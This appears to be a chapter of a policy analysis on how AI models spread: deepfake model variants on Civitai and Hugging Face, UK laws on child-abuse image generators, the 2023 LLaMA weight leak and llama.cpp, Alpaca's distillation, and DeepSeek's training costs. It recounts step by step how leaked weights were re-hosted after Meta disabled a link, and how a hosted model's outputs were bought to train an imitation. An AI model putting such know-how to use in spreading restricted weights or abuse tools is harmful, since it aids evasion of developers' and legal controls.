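Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute wanted to measure how many downloadable variants exist to depict real, identifiable people. They first collected data on every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", after an initial check satisfied them that almost all of these models were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of real people. They found 34,439 models, which had been downloaded a total of 14,908,183 times since November 2022. About 80% were tagged as LoRAs.

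Some of the subjects were not famous. More than 1,000 of the models had tags linking the subject to Instagram, and one of those subjects had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women. Those 100 accounted for just under 10% of downloads, so a website that removed only its most popular deepfake models would still host the models behind most downloads.

The models came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had posted 975. Nearly half the accounts had posted only one model each, so the rest had posted about 96% of the total. Banning repeat uploaders might therefore achieve more than deleting models one at a time, at least until they opened new accounts. Few of them can have been motivated by tips, which came to roughly $1,500 across all the models, but a variant costs almost nothing to make and nothing to give away, so people do not need to be paid to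 do it.

In a second part of the study, the researchers labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux by hand, judging from names and descriptions. Flux is a newer open-weight image model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. The variants came from Civitai and the much larger hub Hugging Face, and the researchers left out rarely used ones.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
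| Stable Diffusion variants examined | 3,872 | 7,119 |
| Deepfake variants among them | 11 (0.3%) | 799 (11%) |
| Flux variants examined | 1,286 | 3,072 |
| Deepfake variants among them | 186 (14%) | 1,085 (35%) |

Women were the subjects of 96% of the deepfake variants. The share of deepfakes was much higher for Flux than for Stable Diffusion, and by December 2024 deepfakes made up 44% of the Flux add-ons on Civitai. By then, people who wanted to make deepfakes could move to Flux, a better model, whatever anybody did about Stable Diffusion.

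Not all deepfakes are sexual, and the study could not count how many of the resulting pictures were. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images and relied on what uploaders wrote. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", while well under 1% had an explicit tag such as "nude". Civitai forbade sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags, so the tags probably understate how many models were intended for sexual images. Download counts also don't show how many pictures were made, since one person may never use a model they download and another may make thousands of images with it. The study also left out anything shared privately.

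### Control over the data and the download sites

The first important attempt to control Stable Diffusion after its release concerned its training data. The model was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a public index of more than five billion image links with captions. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that the index included links to images of child sexual abuse.

Removing such links matters for the victims and for any model later trained on the index, but it doesn't change weights that already exist and may not fully protect new models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them taken down, explains in *Harm without limits* (2026) that image models can combine concepts they learned separately, so a model could produce abusive images without having been trained on any. The foundation also describes offenders who fine-tune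 models on such images themselves.

Download sites have more direct control because they can delete a file and refuse further uploads. They had little reason to delete Stable Diffusion itself, a general-purpose tool with many ordinary uses. Version 1.5 was still being downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face when Hawkins and colleagues were writing, more than two years after the first release. Variants are easier to identify, since a model trained to reproduce one woman's face is made for that purpose and is often named after her.

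At the time of the study, Hugging Face banned content that depicted people without their explicit consent. Civitai banned sexual or suggestive pictures of real people but did not clearly ban the models that could make them. Uploaders could follow Civitai's rules by illustrating a model with non-sexual, non-suggestive pictures, whatever other people used it to make. This may help explain why Civitai had so many more deepfake variants. The comparison is imperfect because the two sites attract different users, and Hugging Face had nearly 200 such variants despite its rule.

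Civitai's rule on children was clearer, and the company seems to have enforced it. It banned photorealistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed to produce them. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse imagery and removing five to ten models a month. This is fairly good evidence that a website can keep a category of file off its own pages, but it doesn't show that the people behind those 400 attempts gave up. In December 2025, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation examined one forum on the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software, and found 202 models for making abuse images.

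### Making possession a crime

Deleting a model from a website doesn't remove the copies on people's computers, but a government can make it a crime to keep them. In the UK, section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "CSA image-generator", a tool for producing images of child sexual abuse. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The definition covers programs, electronic information and online services, but only if they were made or adapted to create such images.

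That wording would cover a small add-on file trained to produce abuse images, but not an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion, which nobody made for that purpose. The offence therefore does not affect the model's millions of other users.

People have a defence if they did not know what the file was and had no cause to suspect it, or if somebody sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Police, intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom have exemptions for their work. A company that hosts other people's files is not guilty if it did not know what a user had uploaded and promptly removes the file or blocks access once it finds out. A website that ignores a credible report therefore risks prosecution, as do any directors who consented.

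The offence was not yet in force in late July 2026, when the government's online text of the Act still marked section 72 as "prospective". The law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) dates the Act's final approval to 29 April and says only some provisions took effect on 29 June. Ministers set most of the other starting dates by regulation under section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

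A criminal law cannot recall a file, and to enforce it police first have to find the computer, as with cloned voices. The Internet Watch Foundation calls the add-ons "highly resilient" to removal because they are small, work offline and can be passed on through encrypted channels. Laws also differ between countries, so a British offender can download a file from a country where having it is legal. According to the foundation, no US federal law explicitly banned such generators in March 2026, and the European Union was still negotiating a ban.

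But police can enforce a possession offence without catching the download. They often seize computers for other reasons, and with this offence in force they could bring charges over the tool even if they found no images. The offence may also cover files that people saved years ago. Other parts of the same Act, which ban certain pornographic images, took effect in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* quotes the Ministry of Justice's view that possession is a continuing act, so anyone who still had the images on that day could be committing an offence. If the courts take the same view of image generators, everyone who holds one will have to delete it or break the law. This is the closest a government can come to recalling the software, and it depends on people being afraid of getting caught.

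Sellers are more exposed than private users because the police can find the same advertisements that customers do. The Internet Watch Foundation has seen people advertise abuse images, and courses in how to make them, on the ordinary web.

For images of adults, the UK has concentrated on the images rather than the tools that make them. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought into force, on 6 February 2026, offences of creating a fake intimate image of an adult or asking someone else to create one. These offences apply whichever model a person uses and wherever it runs, so nobody has to decide what a general-purpose tool is for. But they apply only after someone has made or requested an image.

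### Rising counts and what might explain them

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic depictions of child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. The other 4,586 were images, the total given in the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 images in the first half of 2026. That is 38% more than 4,586; Pandey's 40% is based on a slightly lower figure for 2025. The IWF's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* confirms that the six-month count exceeded the total for the whole of the previous year.

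Children are also reporting more suspected fake sexual images of themselves. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* covers a service through which under-18s can report sexual images of themselves. The service received 420 reports of images that the child believed were fake in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

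There is no sign in these figures that earlier efforts, such as cleaning up training data or deleting variants, have reduced the total. That doesn't mean the efforts failed, because the numbers might have risen faster without them. The figures include only what analysts found, which depends partly on where the analysts looked, and they do not separate images made with Stable Diffusion from those made with newer or hosted models. The UK's possession offence was not in force during the period covered, so the figures can't be used to judge its effect.

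The clearest evidence that control changes what offenders do comes from their own forums. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation have seen members warn each other against hosted image generators because the company might keep records and identify users. Some forums ban people who use such services. Fear of being traced has evidently changed these offenders' behavior, but so far by driving them to models they can run at home.

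## The LLaMA leak and llama.cpp: from restricted release to laptops in weeks

Six months after Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public, Meta took a more cautious approach with LLaMA, a family of language models. It offered the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, somebody put the files on a public file-sharing network, and a week after that, people were running the smaller models on laptops.

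### Four models and their training

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), published on 24 February, announced a licence that ruled out commercial use. Meta would decide case by case which academics, officials, civil society groups and industry laboratories got access. Applicants filled in a Google form. The setup instructions in Meta's *LLaMA* explain that Meta emailed approved applicants a download link to paste into a short script.

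LLaMA came in four sizes. The table combines training figures from *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) with file sizes from the usual formula. Costs are based on renting an Nvidia A100 chip for $2 an hour, a typical price at the time.

| Model | Parameters | Training, A100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | 16-bit file | 4-bit file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.7 billion | 82,432 | $165,000 | 13.4 GB | 3.4 GB |
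| 13B | 13.0 billion | 135,168 | $270,000 | 26 GB | 6.5 GB |
| 33B | 32.5 billion | 530,432 | $1.06 million | 65 GB | 16.3 GB |
| 65B | 65.2 billion | 1,022,362 | $2.04 million | 130.4 GB | 32.6 GB |

The largest model trained on 2,048 chips for about 21 days, using nearly seven times as many chip-hours as Stable Diffusion. At that price, the four final runs together would have cost about $3.5 million, which was only part of the project's expense. Touvron and colleagues estimate that the whole project used 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity over about five months, including 777 for the final runs.

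The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on most benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects, it scored 46.9% against GPT-3's 43.9%. But GPT-3 dated from 2020, and OpenAI had better models by the time Meta released LLaMA. One of them scored 77.4% on MMLU, compared with 63.4% for the largest LLaMA model.

Meta got so much out of a small model by training it for longer than the usual advice recommended. Earlier research on getting the best model from a fixed training budget had suggested about 200 billion tokens of text for a model with 10 billion parameters. Touvron and colleagues trained their 7B model on a trillion. They reasoned that a small model costs less to run, so a developer who expects heavy use should be willing to spend more on training it. Meta's one-time spending on extra training also made inference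 cheaper for everyone who obtained the file, including people Meta had not intended to give it to.

### How the files got out

On 2 or 3 March, a user called llamanon posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) dates the post to Thursday evening, Indian time, while CyberScoop and The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) date it to Friday. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

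The link led to a torrent. People who download a file through BitTorrent also send pieces of it to one another, so there was no central server that Meta could get shut down. Willison (2023) writes in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* that somebody proposed adding the link to Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub.

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts on GitHub as shawwn, found the torrent slow and looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained the leaker's own download link from Meta, apparently left in by accident, and it still worked. Presser described what followed in an interview with The Verge and later published the full interview. Presser used the link to download the models from Meta's servers within about half an hour and told others how to do the same. Meta disabled the link within two hours. About 90 minutes later, Presser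 had copied all the files to a storage service run by the internet company Cloudflare and pointed the download script there.

The four models totaled 235 GB, almost exactly what the file-size formula gives at 16 bits per weight. Storage companies normally charge for data that leaves their servers. At an assumed 5 cents a gigabyte, each full set downloaded would have cost Presser about $12, and a thousand sets about $12,000. Those fees would be small for a company but not for a hobbyist giving away thousands of copies, so it mattered that Cloudflare charged nothing for outgoing data. A home connection of 100 megabits a second could download the full set in a little over five hours, or the smallest model in 18 minutes.

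### One leak is enough

Meta's application form controlled only who received a copy directly from Meta, so people could get one from a recipient, or from someone further down the line, without applying. If each recipient independently has the same chance of leaking the file, a short formula gives the chance that at least one of them will.

> Chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − chance per recipient)^(number of recipients)

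Suppose Meta approved 1,000 people and each had a 0.5% chance of passing the file on. The chance that all of them kept it to themselves would be 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.7%, so the chance of at least one leak would be about 99.3%.

| Recipients, each with a 0.5% chance of leaking | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

Better screening has limited value. To keep the total risk of a leak below 5% with 1,000 recipients, Meta would have had to choose people who each had at most about a 1 in 19,500 chance of leaking, and a web form can hardly distinguish them from people with a 1 in 200 chance. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that recipients are independent, which they aren't, since colleagues share computers and habits. But that dependence would have to be very strong to keep the risk low with this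 many recipients.

A personal download link ought to make people more careful. Presser thought Meta could identify the leaker by comparing the link in the torrent with its own records, and doubted that the leaker was an employee. Identifying the leaker might discourage others from leaking, but it would not recover any of the files.

In 2019, OpenAI had been much more restrictive with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It published smaller versions first and held back the largest for nine months, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). In the meantime it worked with four outside organisations, which signed a legal agreement, used the larger models through a secure interface, or both. Even if all four had held the model file, the assumed 0.5% chance of a leak from each would put the total risk at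 only 2%.

During those nine months, though, students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University separately reproduced GPT-2 without leaked weights, and the Brown group published its version. Withholding GPT-2 delayed others somewhat, but Solaiman and colleagues concluded that motivated people could replicate the results whatever OpenAI did.

### Doing without the graphics card

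Most people could make little use of the leaked files at first. Meta's code for running LLaMA was written for Nvidia graphics cards, and *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) puts the price of a sufficiently powerful one at $1,599 or more at the time. By 9 March, volunteers had instructions for running a version quantized to four bits on cards with only 6 GB of memory, according to *Meta's LLaMA 4-bit chatbot guide for language model hackers and engineer* (cedrickchee, 2023). Quantization was therefore already in use on 10 March, when Georgi Gerganov, who had written whisper.cpp, published llama.cpp, a program that could run LLaMA without a graphics card.

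Gerganov described the program as "hacked in an evening", and the file times in a copy of *llama.cpp* (2023) support this, running from 20:56 to 23:46. The user had to supply Meta's weights. One command converted them to a format the program could read, and another rounded them to four bits. The program then loaded the result into ordinary memory and computed each token on the main processor, with code tuned for Apple's chips.

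An ordinary processor was enough because memory bandwidth usually limits the speed. In a sample run in Gerganov's documentation for *llama.cpp*, the 7B model took up about 4 GB, including its scaling factors, and generated a token every 54.5 milliseconds, or about 18 a second. The computer must have read those 4 GB from memory for every token, which takes a bandwidth of about 75 GB a second. With the 16-bit file, the same bandwidth would have allowed fewer than 6 tokens a second.

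When Gerganov released the first version, he had tested only the 7B model, and its text usually became incoherent after 30 or 40 tokens. An early notice in *Inference of Facebook's LLaMA model in pure C/C++* warned that the four-bit files worked only on Apple's chips, so owners of other computers had to use the much slower 16-bit ones. Still, Willison had the 7B model working on a laptop that night and the 13B model, at just under 8 GB, the next morning.

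Within days people had tried it on much weaker machines. On 12 March Artem Andreenko ran the 7B model on a Raspberry Pi with 4 GB of memory. It took about 10 seconds per token, or about 17 minutes for a 100-token answer, probably because the file did not quite fit in memory. On 13 March a Pixel 6 phone produced a token every 26 seconds. The next day an older Pixel 5 produced one every second, according to an update to Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*.

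Running the model well also took some know-how. Many early users thought LLaMA's output was terrible. Presser blamed the settings in Meta's sample code, which made word choice too random and did nothing to discourage repetition. After changing them, Presser found the results close to GPT-3's. This was one enthusiast's impression after a few hours of *Star Trek* questions, but the new settings were easy to share and anyone could try them.

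Gerganov's evening project, llama.cpp, has since become standard software for local inference. By March 2026 it supported 17 kinds of hardware interface, according to Lee and colleagues, and popular programs such as Ollama and LM Studio relied on it. Its founding team joined Hugging Face in February 2026.

### Alpaca: a chatbot for under $600

LLaMA was awkward to use as a chatbot, even with good settings, because it simply continued whatever text it received. A user who wanted an explanation of relativity had to write the beginning of one. On 6 March Presser guessed that a clever research group would turn LLaMA into something like ChatGPT within a year or so. A group at Stanford University announced its attempt on 13 March.

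For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written. They gave examples from this set to text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's hosted models, and had it write similar ones until they had 52,000, for which OpenAI charged less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on this data, which took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation.

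Five of the Stanford students compared answers from Alpaca and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in a blind test. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The test was small, covered only single replies, and was judged by people who had built one of the two models. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that it was limited. They also found that Alpaca made things up more often than OpenAI's model. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it had not been since 1974. The test is decent evidence that Alpaca had learned to respond in the style of a good assistant, but much weaker evidence that it had as much factual knowledge as OpenAI's model.

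The $600 figure also leaves out nearly everything that made Alpaca possible. Meta had already used 82,432 chip-hours to train the 7B model, and the Stanford team used another 24. OpenAI had paid to develop the model that wrote the examples. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the project took nearly two months of work, which the $600 doesn't cover. Once a developer has trained a capable base model and released it or lost control of it, adapting it costs very little.

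The Stanford team tried to release Alpaca carefully. It banned commercial use, partly because Meta's licence did and partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its models to develop competitors. It added a content filter and a watermark to the public demonstration, which it later took down because of hosting costs and the filter's inadequacy. It also asked Meta for guidance before releasing the weights, but it published the data and the recipe straight away. Later in March, Eric J. Wang, a Stanford graduate, published Alpaca-LoRA, a version made with the kind of small add-on files that people were already using for Stable Diffusion. According to its documentation, it could run on a Raspberry Pi computer that cost $55 at the time. Anyone with the leaked LLaMA weights could now have something close to Alpaca without waiting for Meta to answer Stanford.

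### Takedowns, a letter from the Senate and Llama 2

On 20 March Meta sent GitHub a copyright complaint about Presser's download script. In the complaint, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), Meta also said that most of the copies other users had made of the project were infringing, and GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories. Meta also tried to have copies removed from Hugging Face, where an employee, osanseviero, announced in *Legal issue(s)* that Meta wanted a page removed and invited both sides to discuss it in public.

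Meta had a better legal position than Microsoft later had with VibeVoice, because it had never given the public permission to pass on the weights, but this made little difference in practice. The GitHub project held a script that fetched the files from elsewhere, so removing it made the files harder to find but didn't delete them. The torrent kept working as long as some people kept sharing it.

On 6 June the senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023). They argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread, given how little it had done to prevent it. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what safeguards it had used, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own servers. They complained that LLaMA would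 write a note pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, a request that ChatGPT refused. Their one example of the public actually misusing LLaMA was less serious. People had used it to write profiles and automate conversations on Tinder.

Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but repeated Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach to AI", according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. Later that month, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* described plans for a version that businesses could use. That version, Meta's *Llama 2*, arrived on 18 July and offered models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to "individuals, creators, researchers and businesses of all sizes". People still had to request a link by email, but they no longer had to be researchers.

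Meta might well have released Llama 2 openly even without the leak. It had talked about open science from the start, and according to the senators' letter, its chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success. The leak may still have made the decision easier, since Meta had already lost control of the first version and could see how much outsiders did with it.

### Was restriction futile, or just badly done?

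Some observers saw the leak as an argument for openness, since restrictions would mostly hinder responsible users. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that bad actors would use the leaked weights while conscientious researchers obeyed Meta's licence. Its example was Stanford's decision to hold back Alpaca's weights.

Others thought Meta had been too free with the weights. The Verge quoted the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who expected "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" and called the release a terrible idea. The senators' question about Meta's servers points to the same conclusion. Meta could have kept the weights and let researchers send prompts to the model, or let them run their own experiments on its machines. Prompts alone would have ruled out much of the research Meta wanted to encourage, because studying how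 a model works or retraining it requires access to the weights. Experiments on Meta's machines would have allowed more of this research, but Meta would have had to pay for the computing and supervise it.

The case against restriction is convincing for what Meta did, because sending complete copies to a large number of people and trusting all of them is close to publishing with a delay. But a company may still be able to keep weights private if it never hands them out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have served their leading models to millions of customers without sending them the weights, and no public leak of those models comparable to LLaMA's has come to light. The best-known later leak, like Meta's, involved weights that the company had shared with outsiders. In January 2024 a compressed copy of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch,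 said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

The absence of known cases is fairly good evidence that closely held weights rarely become public, but poor evidence about how often anyone has stolen them. A leak on 4chan is public, whereas a government or rival company that stole a model would have every reason to keep quiet and use it privately. The victim might not notice the theft, or might not disclose it. Such a thief could probably also afford a data centre, so the cost of running a very large model would not protect it.

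Keeping a model's weights private doesn't fully prevent others from copying its abilities, either. Without access to the weights of text-davinci-003, the Stanford team bought less than $500 worth of its answers from OpenAI, like any other customer, and used them to train a passable imitation.

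## DeepSeek and the rising cost of training

Stanford's $600 chatbot depended on models that Meta and OpenAI had spent far more to develop. If the best models keep getting more expensive to develop, fewer companies will be able to make them, which might offset the ease of copying them. But in December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V3, a language model about as capable as the leading hosted models of the time, and reported a training cost of $5.6 million.

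### What the $5.6 million covered

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. The company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for a little under two months, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU, the multiple-choice test on which the largest LLaMA model had scored 63.4%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on a later model, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 87.2% on the same test and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 88.3%.

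DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It later did the same for R1, a reasoning model that it built on V3.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, final adjustments | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3, total** | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
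| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1, preparing examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1, training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1, total** | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The chip-hours for V3 are believable. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, three times as many as generating text.

> 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

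Each chip had to average about 327 trillion operations a second to do that in 2.788 million chip-hours. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* puts the H800's peak at 989 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic, and assumes that developers achieve 15% to 35% of the peak in this kind of training. V3's average is 33% of that peak. DeepSeek also did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster, so the required speed was further below the chips' limit. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) made a similar calculation and got about 2.5 million chip-hours.

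But DeepSeek spent more than $5.6 million to develop V3. According to the technical report, that figure leaves out earlier research and test runs on the model's design, methods and data. Some of that work went into its predecessor, V2, where DeepSeek had already tried V3's two main design features. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs made up 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers. If V3's final run was a similar share of DeepSeek's spending, the full computing bill would have been about $25 million to $58 million.

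The figure also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that staff pay, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing four large models, among them GPT-3 and GPT-4. A rental price covers an hour's use of a chip, but a company that owns its chips has to pay for them up front. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost $61 million, not counting servers and networking.

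The $5.6 million figure is still useful for comparing final training runs. The same method gives $2.04 million for the largest LLaMA model, so V3's run cost less than three times as much and produced a far better model.

### R1: cheap to add, slower to answer

DeepSeek made R1 mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training makes its more successful attempts more likely. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program checked them, for example by running code against tests, and DeepSeek scored each answer against the average for that question. This meant people didn't have to write solutions for the model to imitate. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. R1 reached 79.8%, about the same as OpenAI's hosted reasoning model o1.

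The $294,000 for R1 is about 5% of the figure for V3. It excludes the cost of V3 itself, which DeepSeek built R1 from, and the cost of preliminary experiments on a smaller model.

Running the improved model costs more because reinforcement learning taught it to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. DeepSeek later collected sample answers from a partly trained version of R1, and its answers to mathematics questions averaged 6,094 tokens. R1 has as many active parameters as V3, so an answer of that length takes about 12 times as much computation as a 500-token reply from V3. The cost of training a model to a given standard and the cost of running it at that standard can move in opposite directions.

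### What the leading developers spend

Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models whose training runs were among the ten largest when the models came out. The cost of such runs rose about 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2023. The study counted electricity and the value that the hardware lost during each run. By this measure GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, although buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. The $100 million that NTIA cites for GPT-4 lies between the two. If the trend had continued, the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

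More recent figures cover whole companies. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending was growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. This spending includes the cost of serving customers, so its growth doesn't show that the cost of a single training run is rising faster than it used to.

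Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Of that, $2.38 billion went on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

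The final runs seem to be a small part of this spending. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. That ceiling is 30 times the total for V3. At V3's cost per operation, a run of that size would cost about $170 million, or less than 3% of the $5.93 billion. Anthropic uses different chips and methods, so its real cost could be quite different, but it would have to be many times higher for one such run to account for most of the spending.

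On the forum LessWrong, backslashN worried in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that international agreements based on monitoring large computing centres would miss models this cheap to train. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement was consistent with its largest models having used more than 10²⁶ operations. The word "most" in that statement leaves room for exceptions.

Kaplan's disclosure still weakens the idea that the size of a training run will keep powerful models in a few hands. Frontier companies spend much of their money finding out what works, and a competitor that learns the answer from publications, former employees or the model's behaviour can skip some of those experiments. Epoch AI looked for signs of this in how companies divide their budgets, since a follower should be able to spend less on experiments and put a larger share into final training runs. MiniMax put a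 larger share into final runs, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and Epoch AI considers three companies too few to draw a firm conclusion.

### Why expensive models tend to stay hosted

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an industry commentary, counts only five companies that have been able to spend the billions needed for a leading model, and considers three of them unsuccessful.

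Costs on that scale give a developer a strong reason to keep the weights private. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion serving its customers. The remaining $13.9 billion went towards research, training, staff and payments to the cloud companies that resell Claude. If Anthropic published the weights, those cloud companies could offer the same model without paying for research. Competition would push the price down towards the cost of serving, and Anthropic would lose most of the money that pays for the next model.

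DeepSeek had less to lose by publishing its models. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and some of their income is indirect, through cloud services and advertising. A developer that sells little access to its models gives up little by publishing them, and it may gain users, recruits and a reputation. That could change for a Chinese developer if its sales and training costs both grow. So whether developers keep expensive models private depends on how they make money as well as on what training costs.

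Once someone publishes or leaks a model, the cost of training no longer slows its spread. At 8 bits per weight, V3 is a 671 GB file, which takes about 15 hours to download at 100 megabits a second. If DeepSeek had spent $5 billion to train a model of the same size, the file would be more valuable to a thief but would still take 15 hours to download.

### Copying a model and reproducing it

People can get a model's abilities without its developer's permission by copying its weights or by training a similar model. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release its weights, so Ben Cottier's 2022 study of how models of GPT-3's class had spread mostly traced how other developers trained their own. Meta announced OPT-175B, a model the same size as GPT-3, in May 2022, two years after GPT-3, and offered researchers the weights. Copying was much faster in the case of LLaMA, whose weights reached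 the public about a week after Meta gave them to the first approved researchers.

Each developer that reproduces a model needs its own chips, data and engineers, so high training costs limit reproduction. But keeping the original weights secret can't prevent it, and once one developer publishes the weights of a reproduction, everyone else can copy them. The students at Brown University made this possible for GPT-2.

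The number of companies able to train a model is therefore a poor guide to how long its abilities will stay scarce. Five companies can keep an ability scarce if they all keep their weights private and nobody else can afford to train a model that has it. Once training becomes cheap enough for one developer that wants to publish its weights, anyone with the hardware to run the model can use that ability.

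### How quickly reproduction gets cheaper

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates the improvement at about sixfold a year. If the price of computing stays the same, the cost of reaching that level falls to about a sixth each year, and a short formula gives how long a developer with a smaller budget must wait to afford it.

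> Years to wait = log(original cost ÷ budget) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

Suppose a company spends $1 billion to train a model with some new ability. A developer with $10 million has to wait for the cost to fall 100-fold. If the cost falls 6-fold each year, that takes log 100 ÷ log 6, or about 2.6 years, though the result is fairly sensitive to the rate.

| Budget | Cost falls 3-fold a year | 6-fold | 10-fold |
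|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 1 year |
| $10 million | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 2 years |
| $1 million | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 3 years |

Someone who can download a published copy of the $1 billion model waits hours.

Hardware also gets cheaper. Cottier and colleagues assume that a dollar buys about 38% more computing each year, which would shorten the 2.6 years to 2.2. But the calculation depends on the smaller developer getting new algorithms at once, and leading companies keep many of theirs secret. The smaller developer must also pay for experiments and staff, not only the final training run.

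Comparing GPT-4 with V3 gives a rough check on the sixfold estimate. Cottier and colleagues found that using cloud rental prices about doubles their estimates on average, which would put GPT-4's final run at around $80 million. V3 came out 21 months later, roughly matched GPT-4's successor and cost $5.6 million at rental prices. The cost therefore fell 14-fold, or about 4.6-fold a year, from algorithms and cheaper hardware together. Two models are weak evidence, especially when one of the costs is an outside estimate, but they suggest that sixfold is not wildly off.

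The smaller developer in the example has caught up only with an old model. If the leader's spending grew 2.4-fold a year over the same 2.6 years, the cost of its largest run would rise from $1 billion to about $9.5 billion. The leader would also benefit from the 100-fold improvement in algorithms, so matching its newest run with the old algorithms would cost about 950 times as much as the original run. Algorithmic progress therefore makes any given ability cheaper to train, but it doesn't necessarily help followers close the gap.

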